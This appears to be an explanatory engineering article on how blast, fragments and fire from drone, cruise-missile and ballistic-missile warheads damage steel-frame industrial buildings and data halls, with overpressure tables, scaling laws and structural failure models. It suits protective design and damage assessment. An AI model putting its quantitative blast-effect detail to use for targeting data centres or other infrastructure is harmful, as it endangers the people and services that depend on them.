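# How drone, cruise missile and ballistic missile warheads damage large steel-frame industrial buildings and data halls

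## The buildings, the warheads and the evidence

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses computer servers and their electrical and cooling equipment. The servers stand in rows in a data hall, which may be one room or a whole building. From outside, a large data hall looks much like a distribution warehouse. It is wide and low, with a nearly flat roof and often a steel frame. Designers have long planned for storms, earthquakes, fires and power cuts, but few planned for warheads. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, and in October Ukrainian drones hit three belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

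How badly an explosion damages a large steel-frame industrial building or data hall depends on how the building carries its loads, what the warhead contains, and what stands inside the building and next to it. Structural engineers have documented these buildings well, but published figures for the warheads are less precise than they look, and evidence of how the warheads damage the buildings is patchy.

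### How a large steel building stands up

Infosteel's design guide *Steel Buildings in Europe* divides a single-storey steel building into three layers. The first is the main frame of columns, roof beams and bracing. The second is the lighter steel members that span between the frames, called purlins under the roof and side rails along the walls. The third is the cladding, the thin metal sheets or insulated panels that are attached to these members and keep the weather out.

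The main frame is usually one shape repeated many times. In a portal frame, the most common British form according to SteelConstruction.info's *Engineering students' guide to single storey buildings*, two columns carry a pair of sloping rafters, and the joints between them are stiff enough to resist bending. Each frame can therefore resist a sideways push in its own plane without diagonal members. Without bracing, though, a strong wind on the end wall would lean all the frames over together along the length of the building, so the designer adds diagonal bracing in some of the bays, the spaces between neighbouring frames. Bracing in the plane of the roof carries the wind force to the side walls, and bracing in the side walls carries it to the ground. For very long spans designers use trusses, which Infosteel compares with portal frames and simple beams.

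The layers also brace each other. A slender steel beam under load tends to buckle sideways before it breaks. The purlins and side rails stop the rafters and columns from buckling this way, and the cladding sheets do the same for the purlins. Manufacturers' strength tables for purlins typically assume that the cladding is in place, according to SteelConstruction.info, so the roof's calculated strength applies to a roof with its cladding attached.

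That skin is light. Single steel sheeting weighs roughly 7 to 12 kilograms per square metre and insulated panels 10 to 15, and the purlins add about 3. The skin has to carry snow and resist wind, but a wind of 40 metres per second presses on a wall with only about 1 kilopascal (kPa). A nearby explosion can produce many times that pressure, though only for milliseconds.

Expansion joints, which are deliberate gaps through a building's structure, affect how far a collapse can spread. Steel expands in summer and shrinks in winter, and a building more than about 150 metres long or wide generally needs a joint to accommodate the movement. *Data Center*, by Daryl Barone, a structural engineer who designs data centers, describes the usual arrangement as a separate row of columns and beams on each side of a gap 5 to 20 centimetres wide. A single-storey data hall often has two such joints across its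 narrow dimension, which make it structurally three buildings under what looks like one roof. Some designers instead make the frame strong enough to bear the thermal forces, and the hall is then a single structure.

### Where a data hall differs from a warehouse

Data halls and large industrial buildings have similar floor plans. According to Barone, a typical single-storey data hall building measures slightly more than 200 feet by roughly 1,000 (about 60 by 300 metres). Some are far larger. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists a one-storey hall of about 479,721 square feet (44,600 square metres). Microsoft's AI site in Wisconsin has three buildings with a combined 1.2 million square feet (111,000 square metres) under roof, according to w.media's *Microsoft unveils its largest AI data center yet* (2025). Warehouses reach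 the same scale. A logistics complex of the Russian online retailer Wildberries covers 171,900 square metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *A Russian warehouse built to hold 120 million items is burning* (2026).

The Wisconsin site used 26.5 million pounds of structural steel, which gives a rough estimate of 108 kilograms per square metre under roof. Most of the metal is therefore in the frames and supports, and very little is in the sheets that a blast wave would hit first.

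A data hall resembles a warehouse, but its roof may be much heavier. *Design Parameters for Data Center Facilities* (Linwood, 2023) explains that engineers sometimes add a layer of concrete to hold down a light roof against the suction of a tornado. The concrete also strengthens the roof, so owners may put cooling towers and water tanks on it. A slab 75 millimetres thick weighs about 180 kilograms per square metre, ten times as much as panels and purlins. More American halls may get such roofs, because a recent edition of the US loading standard requires important buildings in tornado-prone regions to resist tornado loads (*Design of Fungible Modular Structures for Data Centers*, STRUCTURE magazine). A heavy roof is harder for blast to move, but if its supports fail, far more weight falls on the people below.

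Walls vary just as much. S. A. Miro's *A Structural Engineer's Role Assisting Speed To Market In Data Center Delivery* lists steel framing and precast concrete walls among the packages that contractors order early to save time. One North Carolina prototype has a structure made almost entirely of precast concrete, according to Gensler's *Project Cardinal*. Other halls have large openings in the outer walls for heat exchange equipment. Because data halls differ so much in construction, a result from a sheet-clad warehouse applies only to halls built in roughly the same way.

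A data hall is more densely loaded than a warehouse. Barone puts the design load for ordinary commercial and storage floors at 100 to 150 pounds per square foot and the load from server racks at about 400, close to two tonnes per square metre. Linwood's example of a two-by-four-foot rack holding 3,000 pounds of equipment gives a similar figure. Cable trays and chilled-water pipes add weight, and some of them hang from the structure overhead, where a warehouse may have only lamps and sprinklers.

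The contents of a data hall are also more easily damaged than most warehouse goods, which survive a little dust. Linwood warns that fragments of cracked concrete can get into the servers or the cooling system and cause a shutdown, even where the structure has lost no strength. An engineer's grading of structural damage (light, moderate, severe) can therefore badly understate the owner's loss.

*Conveyance Systems in Data Centers & Structural Design Considerations* (Fairfax, 2024) describes air-cooled data centers in which the data hall takes up about 40 per cent of the space, mechanical and electrical equipment another 40 per cent, and support rooms the rest. At the largest sites, the power and cooling equipment is often separate from the servers and connected to them by pipes, cables and fuel lines, which sometimes run for hundreds of metres. Unlike a warehouse, which can keep storing goods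 without its services, a data hall stops working when it loses power or cooling, even if its roof is intact.

### Three classes of warhead

One-way attack drones are small uncrewed aircraft that carry a warhead and are destroyed when they hit. Cruise missiles are larger and fly under power, usually from a jet engine, all the way to the target. Short-range ballistic missiles fire their rocket motors early in the flight, then mostly coast and fall. Drones typically carry warheads of tens of kilograms, while both types of missile carry warheads of several hundred.

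The rule is becoming less reliable for drones, whose warheads are getting heavier. *Explosive Ordnance Guide for Ukraine* (Seddon, 2025), a reference for bomb-disposal teams, lists the heaviest warhead of the Iranian-designed Shahed-136 at 50 kilograms. Ukraine's military intelligence has since reported a 90-kilogram version, according to *Russian Shahed drones more dangerous after modifications, military intelligence reports* (Bandouil, 2025). *Ukrainian defence company Fire Point presents upgraded FP-1/2 drones with extended range* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian FP-2 drone carries 105 kilograms or, with a new wing, 200, which is more than the warhead of some air-launched missiles.

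Published figures for a single model can differ by a factor of two. *Ministry of Strategic Industries presents FP-1 long-range drone* (Miroshnychenko, 2025) gives up to 120 kilograms for the FP-1, based on an exhibition stand. A year later, the defence publisher Janes (2026) gave its maximum payload as 60 kilograms. Both may be right, since a drone can carry a smaller warhead to make room for fuel, and the later version flies much farther. The gap is smaller for the Fateh-110, an Iranian ballistic missile. *Fateh-110*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives 500 kilograms, and Iran Watch's table gives about 450.

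These numbers give the mass of the whole warhead, which is an explosive charge inside a casing. The casing is usually metal and often accounts for half of the total or more. The table lists total mass and explosive mass for weapons where both figures exist, with a common aircraft bomb for comparison. The bomb's figures come from *Explosive Weapon Effects* (2017), a study by the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), which also published Seddon's guide.

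| Weapon | Warhead, kg | Explosive, kg | Explosive share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed-131/136 drone | up to 50 | 16–20 | 32–40% | Seddon |
| Kh-59 air-launched missile | 148 | 70 | 47% | Seddon |
| Kh-69 cruise missile | 310 | about 150 | 48% | Seddon |
| Kh-101 cruise missile, single warhead | 450 | about 225 | 50% | Seddon |
| Mk 82 aircraft bomb | 231 | 89 | 39% | GICHD |

(The shares are simple division, and the drone's assumes the full 50 kilograms. Even a careful reference has slips: the data box for the Shahed gives 1.6 to 2 kilograms of explosive, while the text beneath it gives 16 to 20. The larger figure is the plausible one for a warhead of that size.)

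Engineers compare charges of different composition by converting each to a TNT equivalent, the mass of TNT that would produce the same blast. Military explosives based on RDX, a more powerful compound than TNT, usually have a TNT equivalent somewhat greater than their own mass. The casing lowers the equivalent because part of the explosion's energy goes into breaking the metal and throwing it.

The conversion to TNT is also inexact, because a blast has both a peak pressure and a duration, and a charge can match TNT on one without matching it on the other. The Open Source Munitions Portal (OSMP), an archive of munition photographs with analysts' notes, documents a Shahed warhead with a thermobaric filling. This filling draws on oxygen from the surrounding air and produces a lower peak pressure but a longer blast than a conventional explosive, so no single TNT figure describes it properly.

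Errors in the mass have a limited effect, at least on blast estimates, because the distance at which a given pressure occurs grows only with the cube root of the charge. The Kh-101 in the table has about twelve times the explosive of the Shahed, but the same pressure reaches only about 2.3 times as far. If the estimate of a drone's charge is off by a factor of two, the distance is off by about a quarter.

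A missile's leftover fuel and its motion can add to the damage from its warhead. Jet-powered missiles arrive with whatever kerosene they have not burned, and for this reason Seddon warns disposal teams that a crashed Kh-59M or Kh-69 may be a fire hazard. Ballistic missiles reach the ground at far higher speed than cruise missiles, as the US National Academies note, and kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. For example, a 200-kilogram drone at 50 metres per second has about as much kinetic energy as the energy in 60 grams of TNT. A one-tonne missile body has the equivalent of 7 or 8 kilograms at 250 metres per second, and about 120 kilograms at 1,000 metres per second. This energy goes mostly into smashing what the body hits and digging into the ground, so adding it to the warhead's TNT figure would overstate the air blast.

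### Blast, fragments and fire

According to GICHD, explosive weapons do direct damage through blast, fragmentation and heat. Blast is a wave of compressed air that moves faster than sound. Its load on a surface depends on its overpressure, which is the pressure above normal, and its impulse, which is the overpressure added up over the time it acts. Fragments are pieces of the casing, thrown out at speeds that can exceed two kilometres per second. Torn sheeting, glass and broken concrete from the building also become projectiles. This secondary debris is generally larger and slower than the casing fragments.

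The flash of heat from a conventional high-explosive warhead is very short and reaches only the immediate surroundings, and GICHD treats it as a minor hazard compared with blast and fragments. However, the warhead can also ignite packaging, insulation, cable, diesel or leftover missile fuel. Blast and fragments do their damage within seconds, while the resulting fire can burn for hours and spread well beyond the area damaged by the explosion. The extent of the fire therefore depends more on the building and its contents than on the size of the warhead.

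### What the evidence consists of

Instrumented tests provide the cleanest evidence because engineers set off a known charge at a measured distance and record the pressure and the response. They usually test a panel, a column or a small structure, since hardly anyone can afford to destroy a 300-metre hall full of servers. Many tests also use bare charges, which throw no casing fragments and start no fires. A good test is therefore much more useful for predicting whether a wall sheet will fail than whether the building will be usable the next day.

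Surveys from past wars have the opposite strengths. In the Second World War, British and American teams inspected bombed factories and recorded the damage to real buildings and their contents. Those factories had more masonry and older forms of steelwork than a modern shed, and the bombs were often heavier than today's drone warheads. Industrial accidents can damage modern buildings, and investigators study them carefully. The 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, for instance, damaged nearby offices and warehouses. But the explosion came from a cloud of fuel vapour, which pushes on walls and roofs for longer than a compact charge. Investigators can compare the damage with that from a warhead only after allowing for this difference.

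There are many images of strikes since 2022 but few measurements. Satellite pictures show holes, scorch marks and missing roof sheets, and they allow a fair estimate of how much of a roof a fire has destroyed. They do not show damage inside the building. Smoke and water may have ruined all the equipment in a hall with a small hole, while a large hole may be above an empty bay.

Owners know what happened inside their buildings but usually disclose little. Amazon's notice to its customers, as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, is more informative than most. It mentions physical damage, disrupted power and further damage from fire suppression water, which satellite images would not have shown. But it is a service notice, not an engineering report, and a company in that position has reasons to reassure its customers and perhaps an insurance claim to consider.

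The warring parties have stronger motives to distort their accounts. After the strike on the Wildberries complex, Euromaidan Press drew on a Ukrainian monitoring channel, the drone's manufacturer, the regional governor and the retailer. The governor's confirmation of the strike and the retailer's confirmation of a fire are solid, since neither had any interest in inventing them. The manufacturer is a poor source on the extent of the damage. Statements that run against the speaker's interest are the most useful. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reported that Russian state media had conceded the loss of several modules at a Yandex site. That admission carries more weight than the same claim from Ukraine would have.

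The average damage in published cases is higher than the average damage per hit, because the press favours strikes that produce a column of smoke. The chief executive of Fire Point, which makes the FP-1 and FP-2, told Janes in June 2026 that Ukraine carries out 5 to 20 strikes a day with the company's weapons, but the press describes the damage from only a few of them. A drone that falls in a car park, or punches through a roof and burns out on a concrete floor, rarely gets an article. Nobody outside the two armed forces has the figures to calculate the difference.

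Even when a strike is well documented, the size of the warhead is often unknown. Shahed drones carry several types of warhead, and OSMP notes that analysts cannot tell which type was used unless the warhead is visible. Warheads are seldom visible after they detonate. Reports may also omit how many drones reached the target, so damage from two or three explosions and a fire can be mistakenly attributed to a single drone.

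## How the blast reaches a wide, low building

Analysts can put limits on a warhead's blast without knowing its exact size, because engineers have measured how the blast from TNT weakens with distance and published the results as curves. When the explosion is outside a building, the load on each surface depends mainly on the mass of explosive, the distance and the direction the surface faces. An explosion inside needs a separate calculation because the walls and roof hold in some of the energy.

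### From detonation to shock front

A detonation turns solid explosive into hot gas at very high pressure in a fraction of a millisecond. In TNT, the reaction travels through the charge at nearly 7 kilometres per second (Viano 2023, *Injury and death to armored passenger-vehicle occupants and ground personnel*). The gas expands and pushes the surrounding air outward. Compression heats the air, and pressure waves travel faster through hot air, so the later part of the pressure wave catches up with the earlier part. This forms a shock front, a sudden rise in pressure that moves faster than sound.

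A pressure gauge in the path of the wave reads normal air pressure until the front arrives, then jumps to the peak overpressure. The jump is so quick that designers treat it as instantaneous, as Karlos and Solomos (2013), in *Calculation of Blast Loads for Application to Structural Components*, explain in a guide for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). The pressure then falls back to normal over a few milliseconds or tens of milliseconds. Most engineers describe the fall with Friedlander's equation:

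P(t) = P_so × (1 − t/t_o) × e^(−b·t/t_o)

Here P_so is the peak overpressure, t is the time since the front arrived, t_o is the time the pressure takes to return to normal, and b is a number that sets how sharply the curve bends. The impulse is the area under this curve. For 50 kilograms of TNT at 50 metres, the peak is about 10 kPa and the pressure lasts about 20 milliseconds. If the pressure fell in a straight line, the impulse would be half of 10 times 20, or 100 kPa-milliseconds. The real curve lies below that line, so the impulse is about 85 kPa-milliseconds.

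Engineers need both peak pressure and impulse because parts of a building respond at different speeds. Impulse governs how far a part moves if it takes much longer to bend than the wave takes to pass, while peak pressure matters more for parts that bend quickly. Karlos and Solomos note that most whole structures are in the slower group.

Suction follows the positive phase because the air that the explosion pushed outward overshoots and leaves a region of lower pressure behind it. The suction is weaker than the push but lasts longer, and it is why broken window glass sometimes lies outside a bombed building. Designers usually leave suction out of their calculations because the positive phase causes the main structural damage. Leaving it out is less safe for thin sheeting held by screws than for a concrete wall, because the suction pulls the sheet against its fixings.

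The air behind the blast front also moves in the same direction as the front, creating a wind. *DDESB Blast Effects Computer* (Hamilton, Crull and Swisdak, 2018), the manual for a US Department of Defense spreadsheet, gives a formula for the pressure of this wind. At an overpressure of 10 kPa, the wind adds only about 0.35 kPa, roughly the pressure of a gale. At 170 kPa, it adds more than 80 kPa, which is a large part of the load on anything in its path.

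### What each wall and the roof receive

Engineers call the pressure in the passing blast wave the incident overpressure. A wall that faces the explosion receives more than this because it stops the moving air, and the air arriving behind compresses it further. For a weak wave, this reflected pressure is about twice the incident overpressure. The ratio grows with the strength of the wave, up to eight in the simple theory and higher in experiments, because very hot, dense air does not behave as the theory assumes. *MIL-HDBK-1013/14*, a US military handbook, lists a reflected pressure of 8 pounds per square inch (55 kPa) for an incident overpressure of 3.6 (25 kPa), and 500 (3,450 kPa) for 100 (690 kPa).

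The extra pressure leaks away at the edges of the wall, where air can escape over the roof and around the corners. This happens fast enough to reduce the load on a small building, but mostly not on a large hall. For an invented hall 200 metres long, 60 metres wide and 12 metres high, with one end wall facing the explosion, the clearing formula in Karlos and Solomos's guide gives roughly 95 milliseconds for the relief to take full effect. The positive phase of the waves considered here lasts between 14 and 41 milliseconds, so the middle of the wall is under the reflected pressure throughout that phase.

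The wave travels along the roof and side walls instead of hitting them head on, so they receive roughly the incident pressure. It reaches the rear wall last, by curling over the roof and around the sides. Karlos and Solomos calculate the loads on a building 6 metres square and 3.1 metres high, 27 metres from a charge equal to 1,302 kilograms of TNT. The incident peak at the front is 160 kPa, which their reflection formula converts to about 500 kPa on the front wall. The equivalent peak is 77 kPa on the roof and 80 kPa on the rear wall.

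The roof figure is an average, which makes sense there because the wave is longer than the roof, but makes little sense for a large hall. Structure magazine's *Determination of Blast Loads on Buildings* gives the length of the wave as roughly its speed multiplied by its duration. At 50 metres, the wave from 50 kilograms of TNT is about 7 metres long, and the wave from 500 kilograms is about 13 metres long. On a 200-metre roof, the wave is a narrow band of pressure that takes a little over half a second to cross. By the time it reaches the far end, the pressure and suction at the near end have long since passed. Spreading the load evenly over such a roof would badly underestimate the pressure on the near bays, so engineers have to calculate the load strip by strip.

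### How the load changes with charge and distance

Blast engineers combine the mass of the charge and the distance into a single number, the scaled distance:

Z = R / W^(1/3)

The scaled distance is Z = R/W^(1/3), where R is the distance in metres and W is the charge in kilograms of TNT. Two charges produce the same peak overpressure wherever Z is the same. This is the Hopkinson-Cranz law, and *Frequency Bandwidth of Pressure Sensors Dedicated to Blast Experiments* expresses it in the same way. The cube root appears because a charge's energy grows with its volume. A charge twice as wide holds eight times as much explosive, and its blast pattern is twice as large. In general, a charge with k³ times the mass produces the same peak k times as far away.

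A charge ten times as large therefore produces a given overpressure only about 2.15 times as far away (the cube root of 10). If 50 kilograms produces 10 kPa at 50 metres, 500 kilograms produces it at about 108 metres, and the area within that distance is 4.6 times as large. The pressure also lasts 2.15 times as long, so a surface 108 metres from the larger charge receives the same peak pressure as one 50 metres from the smaller charge, but more than twice the impulse.

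The same law makes it hard to estimate the size of an explosion from the damage, because the estimated charge grows with the cube of the distance. If an investigator places a given pressure 20 per cent too far out, the estimated charge is 73 per cent too large. The 2020 explosion in the port of Beirut left a crater, hundreds of videos and a ruined district as evidence, yet the earlier estimates collected in *Trust-Aware Multimodal Data Fusion for Yield Estimation* (Patel, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2025) range from 0.2 to 1.4 kilotons of TNT. This sevenfold range in mass corresponds to less than a twofold range in the distance at which a given pressure occurs. Photographs of a torn roof give an investigator far less evidence for estimating the size of a drone's warhead.

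Kingery and Bulmash of the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory published the usual curves in 1984. Karlos and Solomos adopt them as their standard and take their charts from the US military manual *UFC 3-340-02 Structures to Resist the Effects of Accidental Explosions*. WBDG, an online library of building standards, lists the manual as active.

The curves for charges on the ground are based on four explosions of 5 to 500 tons of TNT, which Canadian, American and British teams measured in Canada between 1959 and 1964. According to Swisdak's *Simplified Kingery Airblast Calculations*, the 1984 work re-examined those data and added no new tests of this kind. A calculation for 50 kilograms therefore scales the results down by a factor of 100 to 10,000 in mass. Viano still concludes that modern tests generally support the curves, with some exceptions.

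Swisdak's simplified version matches the 1984 curves to within 1 per cent on average. The table below uses it for TNT exploding at ground level in the open. The ground reflects much of the blast upward, so the explosion has the effect of a charge 1.7 to 1.8 times as large in free air, according to Karlos and Solomos. The last column uses their reflection formula for a wall that directly faces the explosion.

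| TNT, kg | Distance, m | Z, m/kg^(1/3) | Incident overpressure, kPa | Incident impulse, kPa-ms | Peak on a facing wall, kPa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 5.4 | 38 | 200 | 86 |
| 50 | 50 | 13.6 | 10 | 85 | 21 |
| 50 | 100 | 27.1 | 4 | 43 | 8 |
| 500 | 20 | 2.5 | 170 | 850 | 530 |
| 500 | 50 | 6.3 | 29 | 380 | 66 |
| 500 | 100 | 12.6 | 11 | 200 | 23 |

At 50 metres, ten times the explosive triples the pressure and multiplies the impulse by about 4.5, both larger increases than the factor of 2.15. Impulse also falls more slowly than pressure with distance. Between 50 and 100 metres from the smaller charge, the pressure falls by a factor of 2.4 and the impulse by a factor of two.

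These figures are upper bounds for warheads with a total mass of 50 or 500 kilograms, because much of that mass is casing. The 20 kilograms of explosive in a 50-kilogram Shahed warhead, counted as TNT, would produce about 7 kPa at 50 metres instead of 10. Even if a warhead were half explosive and its filling were 30 per cent stronger than TNT, its TNT equivalent would be at most 65 per cent of its total mass. The bounds apply only to air blast in the open. Casing fragments can do harm well beyond the distance at which the pressure matters, and a nearby wall can reflect extra blast onto the building.

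### Along a 200-metre hall

Suppose the charge explodes on the ground 20 metres from the end wall of the hypothetical hall, in line with its length. The next table gives the incident overpressure at four points along the building. The figures don't account for the roof's height or the disturbed air near the roof's front edge, so the first row is less accurate than the others.

| Distance along the hall, m | Distance from the charge, m | 50 kg of TNT, kPa | 500 kg of TNT, kPa |
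|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 38 | 170 |
| 50 | 70 | 6.5 | 18 |
| 100 | 120 | 3.2 | 8.7 |
| 200 | 220 | 1.4 | 4.0 |

Most of the pressure drop happens in the first quarter of the building. Fifty metres along, the pressure is about a sixth of its value at the near end for the 50-kilogram charge and about a tenth for the 500-kilogram charge. It falls by a further factor of four or five by the far end. The impulse drops less, by a factor of 11 over the whole length for the smaller charge and 9 for the larger.

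A long hall receives a severe load at one end and a mild one at the other, whereas a small building would receive a fairly even load from the same explosion because its near and far walls are at almost the same distance. The far end of the hall may still be damaged, because the pressure there exceeds the roughly 1 kPa of a 40-metre-per-second wind, though only for tens of milliseconds. Whether thin sheeting survives this depends on the sheet and its fixings.

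The calculation also assumes that the building stays closed. If the front wall gives way, the wave enters and loads the inner faces of the roof and walls. This internal pressure pushes outward, against the pressure on the outer faces, and Karlos and Solomos advise designers to include it when studying how a single wall or panel moves. The wave loses some strength as it breaks through, but may regain pressure when it reflects from partitions inside.

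### When the explosion is inside

Inside a building, a blast wave partly reflects off the floor, roof, walls and equipment, so it may hit the same surface several times within tens of milliseconds. In the open, it passes a given point only once. The later waves are generally weaker than the first, but where two reflections meet, as they do in corners, the pressure can exceed that of the first wave.

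A slower load follows as hot gas from the explosion fills part of the room and heats the air, raising the pressure throughout the enclosed space. According to Karlos and Solomos, the detonation itself releases about a third of an explosive's chemical energy, and the rest is released as the products mix with air and burn. This late burning adds little to the shock wave in the open, but in an enclosure it continues to add to the gas pressure.

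The gas pressure is usually much lower than the pressure of the first shock, but it can last many times longer and so deliver a large impulse. It depends on the energy released per cubic metre of space, so the same explosion produces much less gas pressure in a big undivided hall than in a small room with solid walls. The pressure falls sooner if the gas can escape quickly, a process engineers call venting.

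Light cladding vents well because it has little mass to accelerate. Under a steady gas pressure of 5 kPa, and ignoring the fixings, a roof panel of 12 kilograms per square metre would move one metre in about 70 milliseconds. A concrete slab of 180 kilograms per square metre, like the tornado-resistant roof in Linwood's account, would take about 330 milliseconds. In a real building the pressure would drop as soon as gaps opened, so the light panel would also bring the pressure down sooner. A sheet that tears free of its screws early relieves more pressure than one that stays attached.

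Venting does little to reduce the first shock. In the millisecond or two in which the first wave hits and reflects, even a thin sheet hardly moves, so the air has no opening to escape through. Venting helps afterwards, once the cladding has gone and the gas can escape instead of building up pressure inside. The steel frame then carries less load than it would behind walls that held, but the building is left open to the weather and sheets are scattered around the site.

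Precast concrete walls and a heavy roof resist more pressure before they fail, so they protect better against an explosion outside. With an explosion inside, they hold the gas for longer, which increases the impulse on everything that encloses the room. The walls shield the rooms on the other side if they hold, but break into heavy pieces if they fail. Designers of explosives plants therefore build some walls strong and deliberately leave one wall or the roof weak, so that the pressure vents in a harmless direction. An ordinary data hall is not designed this way, and its strong and weak sides depend on wind loads, the tornado code and the contractor's schedule.

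The building also changes the blast that reaches its neighbours. Hamilton and colleagues' spreadsheet represents an explosion inside a structure as the amount of TNT that would produce the same outside blast if detonated in the open. That amount can be smaller than the real charge, because the structure absorbs part of the blast, or larger, because it focuses the blast in one direction. For such cases the spreadsheet ignores differences between explosives, on the reasoning that the structure's effect is much larger. It covers shipping containers, ships, aircraft shelters and masonry or concrete buildings, but has no option for a sheet-clad steel hall.

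### Where the curves lose accuracy, and what simulation adds

The standard curves are not based on direct measurements very close to the charge. *Temporally and Spatially Resolved Reflected Overpressure Measurements in the Extreme Near Field* compared them with sensor readings taken at such distances. The predicted impulse matched the measurement quite well, but the predicted reflected pressure, 177 megapascals, was much too low, and the predicted duration, 90 microseconds, was much too long. JRC's *Analysis of blast parameters in the near-field for spherical free-air explosions* also reports serious doubts about the curves at small scaled distances, and used simulations there because experiments are scarce. Viano relied on the curves only at scaled distances above 0.4, which is about 1.5 metres from 50 kilograms of TNT and 3.2 metres from 500 kilograms. The distances in the two tables are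 far above that minimum.

The curves are for bare TNT. For a cased warhead, an engineer can reduce the charge to allow for the casing, but the right reduction depends on the metal, its thickness and the explosive, and the best data are often not public. Hamilton and colleagues removed all munition-specific data from the public version of their program, so that version covers only bulk or lightly cased explosives.

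Specialists do not fully agree about the TNT conversion either. Hamilton and colleagues warn that an explosive's TNT equivalence varies with the distance used to calculate it. *A Novel Methodology for Evaluating Positive Phase Blast Wave Loading Parameters* (2026) acknowledges criticism of using a single constant, but argues that the value should not change once the shock has separated from the fireball. For a building 50 metres away, uncertainty about which warhead exploded matters more than this disagreement.

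Other published formulas do not resolve these doubts. Viano cites a comparison of eight models for charges of 0.1 to 1 kilogram, in which the average difference from the Kingery-Bulmash values was 52 per cent. Karlos and Solomos suggest that several older formulas fit badly at short range because their developers had nuclear explosions in mind, which may explain part of the scatter. Weather also adds scatter at low pressures, because wind and layers of warm air bend the wave. Swisdak points out that the original measurements already contain such effects, and that nobody has separated them.

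The curves are least suited to the inside of a building full of equipment. They assume that the wave spreads freely, so they leave out reflections, shielding by obstacles and channelling along narrow passages. *Explosions in complex geometries* rejects them for such cases for this reason. A data hall has long parallel aisles between rows of metal cabinets, with cable trays and pipes overhead. A cabinet may shelter whatever stands behind it, while the wave at the far end of an aisle may be stronger than it would be at the same distance across open ground.

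Computer simulation can represent this by dividing the air into small cells and calculating how mass, momentum and energy pass between neighbouring cells in tiny time steps. An engineer can include the walls, cabinets and openings, and can let a panel come loose at a chosen pressure so that the gas escapes. The simulation produces a separate pressure history for every surface.

A finer grid requires much more computation. Cells 10 centimetres wide would divide the invented hall into 144 million pieces, and that is still coarse for a charge less than half a metre across. Halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by eight and usually doubles the number of time steps, making the computation sixteen times larger. Engineers often reduce it by using a fine grid near the charge and a coarser one farther away.

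A simulation also needs inputs that may be unknown, such as where each cabinet stands, when each fixing fails and what the warhead contained. An engineer designing a new wall can run the simulation for a range of assumed charges and layouts to see how much the result changes. An investigator working from satellite pictures of one damaged hall usually has to guess these inputs, and a finer grid does not make the guesses more accurate.

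## How roof, walls and steel frame fail

A blast usually breaks the weakest parts of a steel-clad building first. The sheets and their fasteners fail at the lowest pressure, then the purlins and wall rails behind them, then the roof deck, and finally the main frames. A contractor can replace sheets bay by bay, but a hall with bent columns may have to be demolished. An owner therefore mainly needs to know which of these parts failed, and over how much of the building.

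### From the sheets to the frame

The cladding's strength is set by the wind and snow loads it is designed to carry. *Blast Damage to Storage Tanks and Steel Clad Buildings* (Atkinson, 2011) gives typical design loads for British warehouses. The walls must resist 0.72 kPa of inward pressure and, away from the corners, 0.51 kPa of suction. The roof must carry 0.6 kPa downward, including snow, and 1.0 to 1.2 kPa of uplift. By contrast, a conventional brick control room suffers serious damage only from about 5 kPa.

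Storms damage metal buildings in the same sequence. The Government of Canada's *Enhanced Fujita scale damage indicators and degrees of damage, chapter 21*, estimates wind speed from the damage to these buildings. Its expected wind speeds are about 145 kilometres per hour for the collapse of overhead doors, 155 for the loss of wall and roof panels, and 190 for the failure of column anchorages, with buckled roof purlins the next step up. Blast is only loosely comparable, because wind blows for minutes and does much of its damage by suction. A blast first pushes a wall sheet against its rails, which puts little load on the screws. The screws carry the load when it reverses, either in the suction phase or when the pressure inside the building exceeds the pressure outside.

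The wall rails and purlins behind the sheets are thin steel strips folded into a Z or C shape. *Improved Blast Capacity of Pre-engineered Metal Buildings using Coupled CFD and FEA* describes a typical American building, 18 by 30 metres in plan and 7.6 metres high at the eaves. Its rails and purlins are 20 centimetres deep, are spaced a little over a metre apart, and generally connect to the frames with two half-inch bolts each. A blast bends these members and also twists them, because the load does not pass through the centre of resistance of a Z shape. The sheeting helps them resist the twisting. It also lowers the pressure on them, because a sheet that dents passes on the same impulse over a longer time.

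A roof deck can be anything from a single sheet to steel decking under insulation or concrete, and its weight strongly affects how it responds to a blast. A roof weighing 15 kilograms per square metre gains about 240 joules of kinetic energy per square metre from an impulse of 85 kPa-milliseconds, roughly what it would receive 50 metres from 50 kilograms of TNT. Adding a tornado-resistant concrete layer of 180 kilograms per square metre reduces that energy to below 20 joules per square metre, and the deck bends much less.

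The main frames fail last, partly because they are stronger and partly because the cladding can only transfer as much force as it can bear. For example, a blast of 21 kPa exerts a total force of about 1,500 kilonewtons on the cladding of a wall bay 6 metres wide and 12 metres high. If the wall's rails give way at 1.5 kPa, about twice the design wind load, they transfer only about 110 kilonewtons to the frame before they yield or tear free. Once the sheets have gone, the wave flows around the bare columns and pushes only on their narrow faces.

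The protection fails when the cladding is as strong as the steel that holds it. It also fails very close to the charge, where the pressure and the wind behind the shock front can bend or break a column with or without cladding.

### A mass on a spring

To predict how far a rail or panel will bend, engineers commonly replace it with a single mass on a spring. The mass stands for the moving part of the wall, the spring for its resistance to bending, and the blast for a force that varies with time:

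m × a + r(x) = p(t)

In this equation, m is the mass per square metre, a is the acceleration, x is the movement at mid-span, r(x) is the resistance at that movement and p(t) is the blast pressure. The resistance rises in proportion to the movement until the steel yields, then stays roughly constant while the steel stretches. Engineers call this a single-degree-of-freedom model because it assumes the wall can move in only one way.

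Two extreme cases can be solved by hand. If the blast is over before the wall has moved much, it acts like a hammer blow. It leaves the wall with a speed of i/m, where i is the impulse, and a kinetic energy of i²/2m. The wall survives if its resistance can absorb that energy before it reaches the greatest movement it can tolerate, x_m. If x_e is the movement at which the steel yields, the smallest impulse that causes failure is

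i_min = √(2m × r × (x_m − x_e/2))

If instead the pressure arrives suddenly and then stays on, the impulse no longer matters. The pressure does work over the whole movement, and the smallest pressure that causes failure is

p_min = r × (1 − x_e/2x_m)

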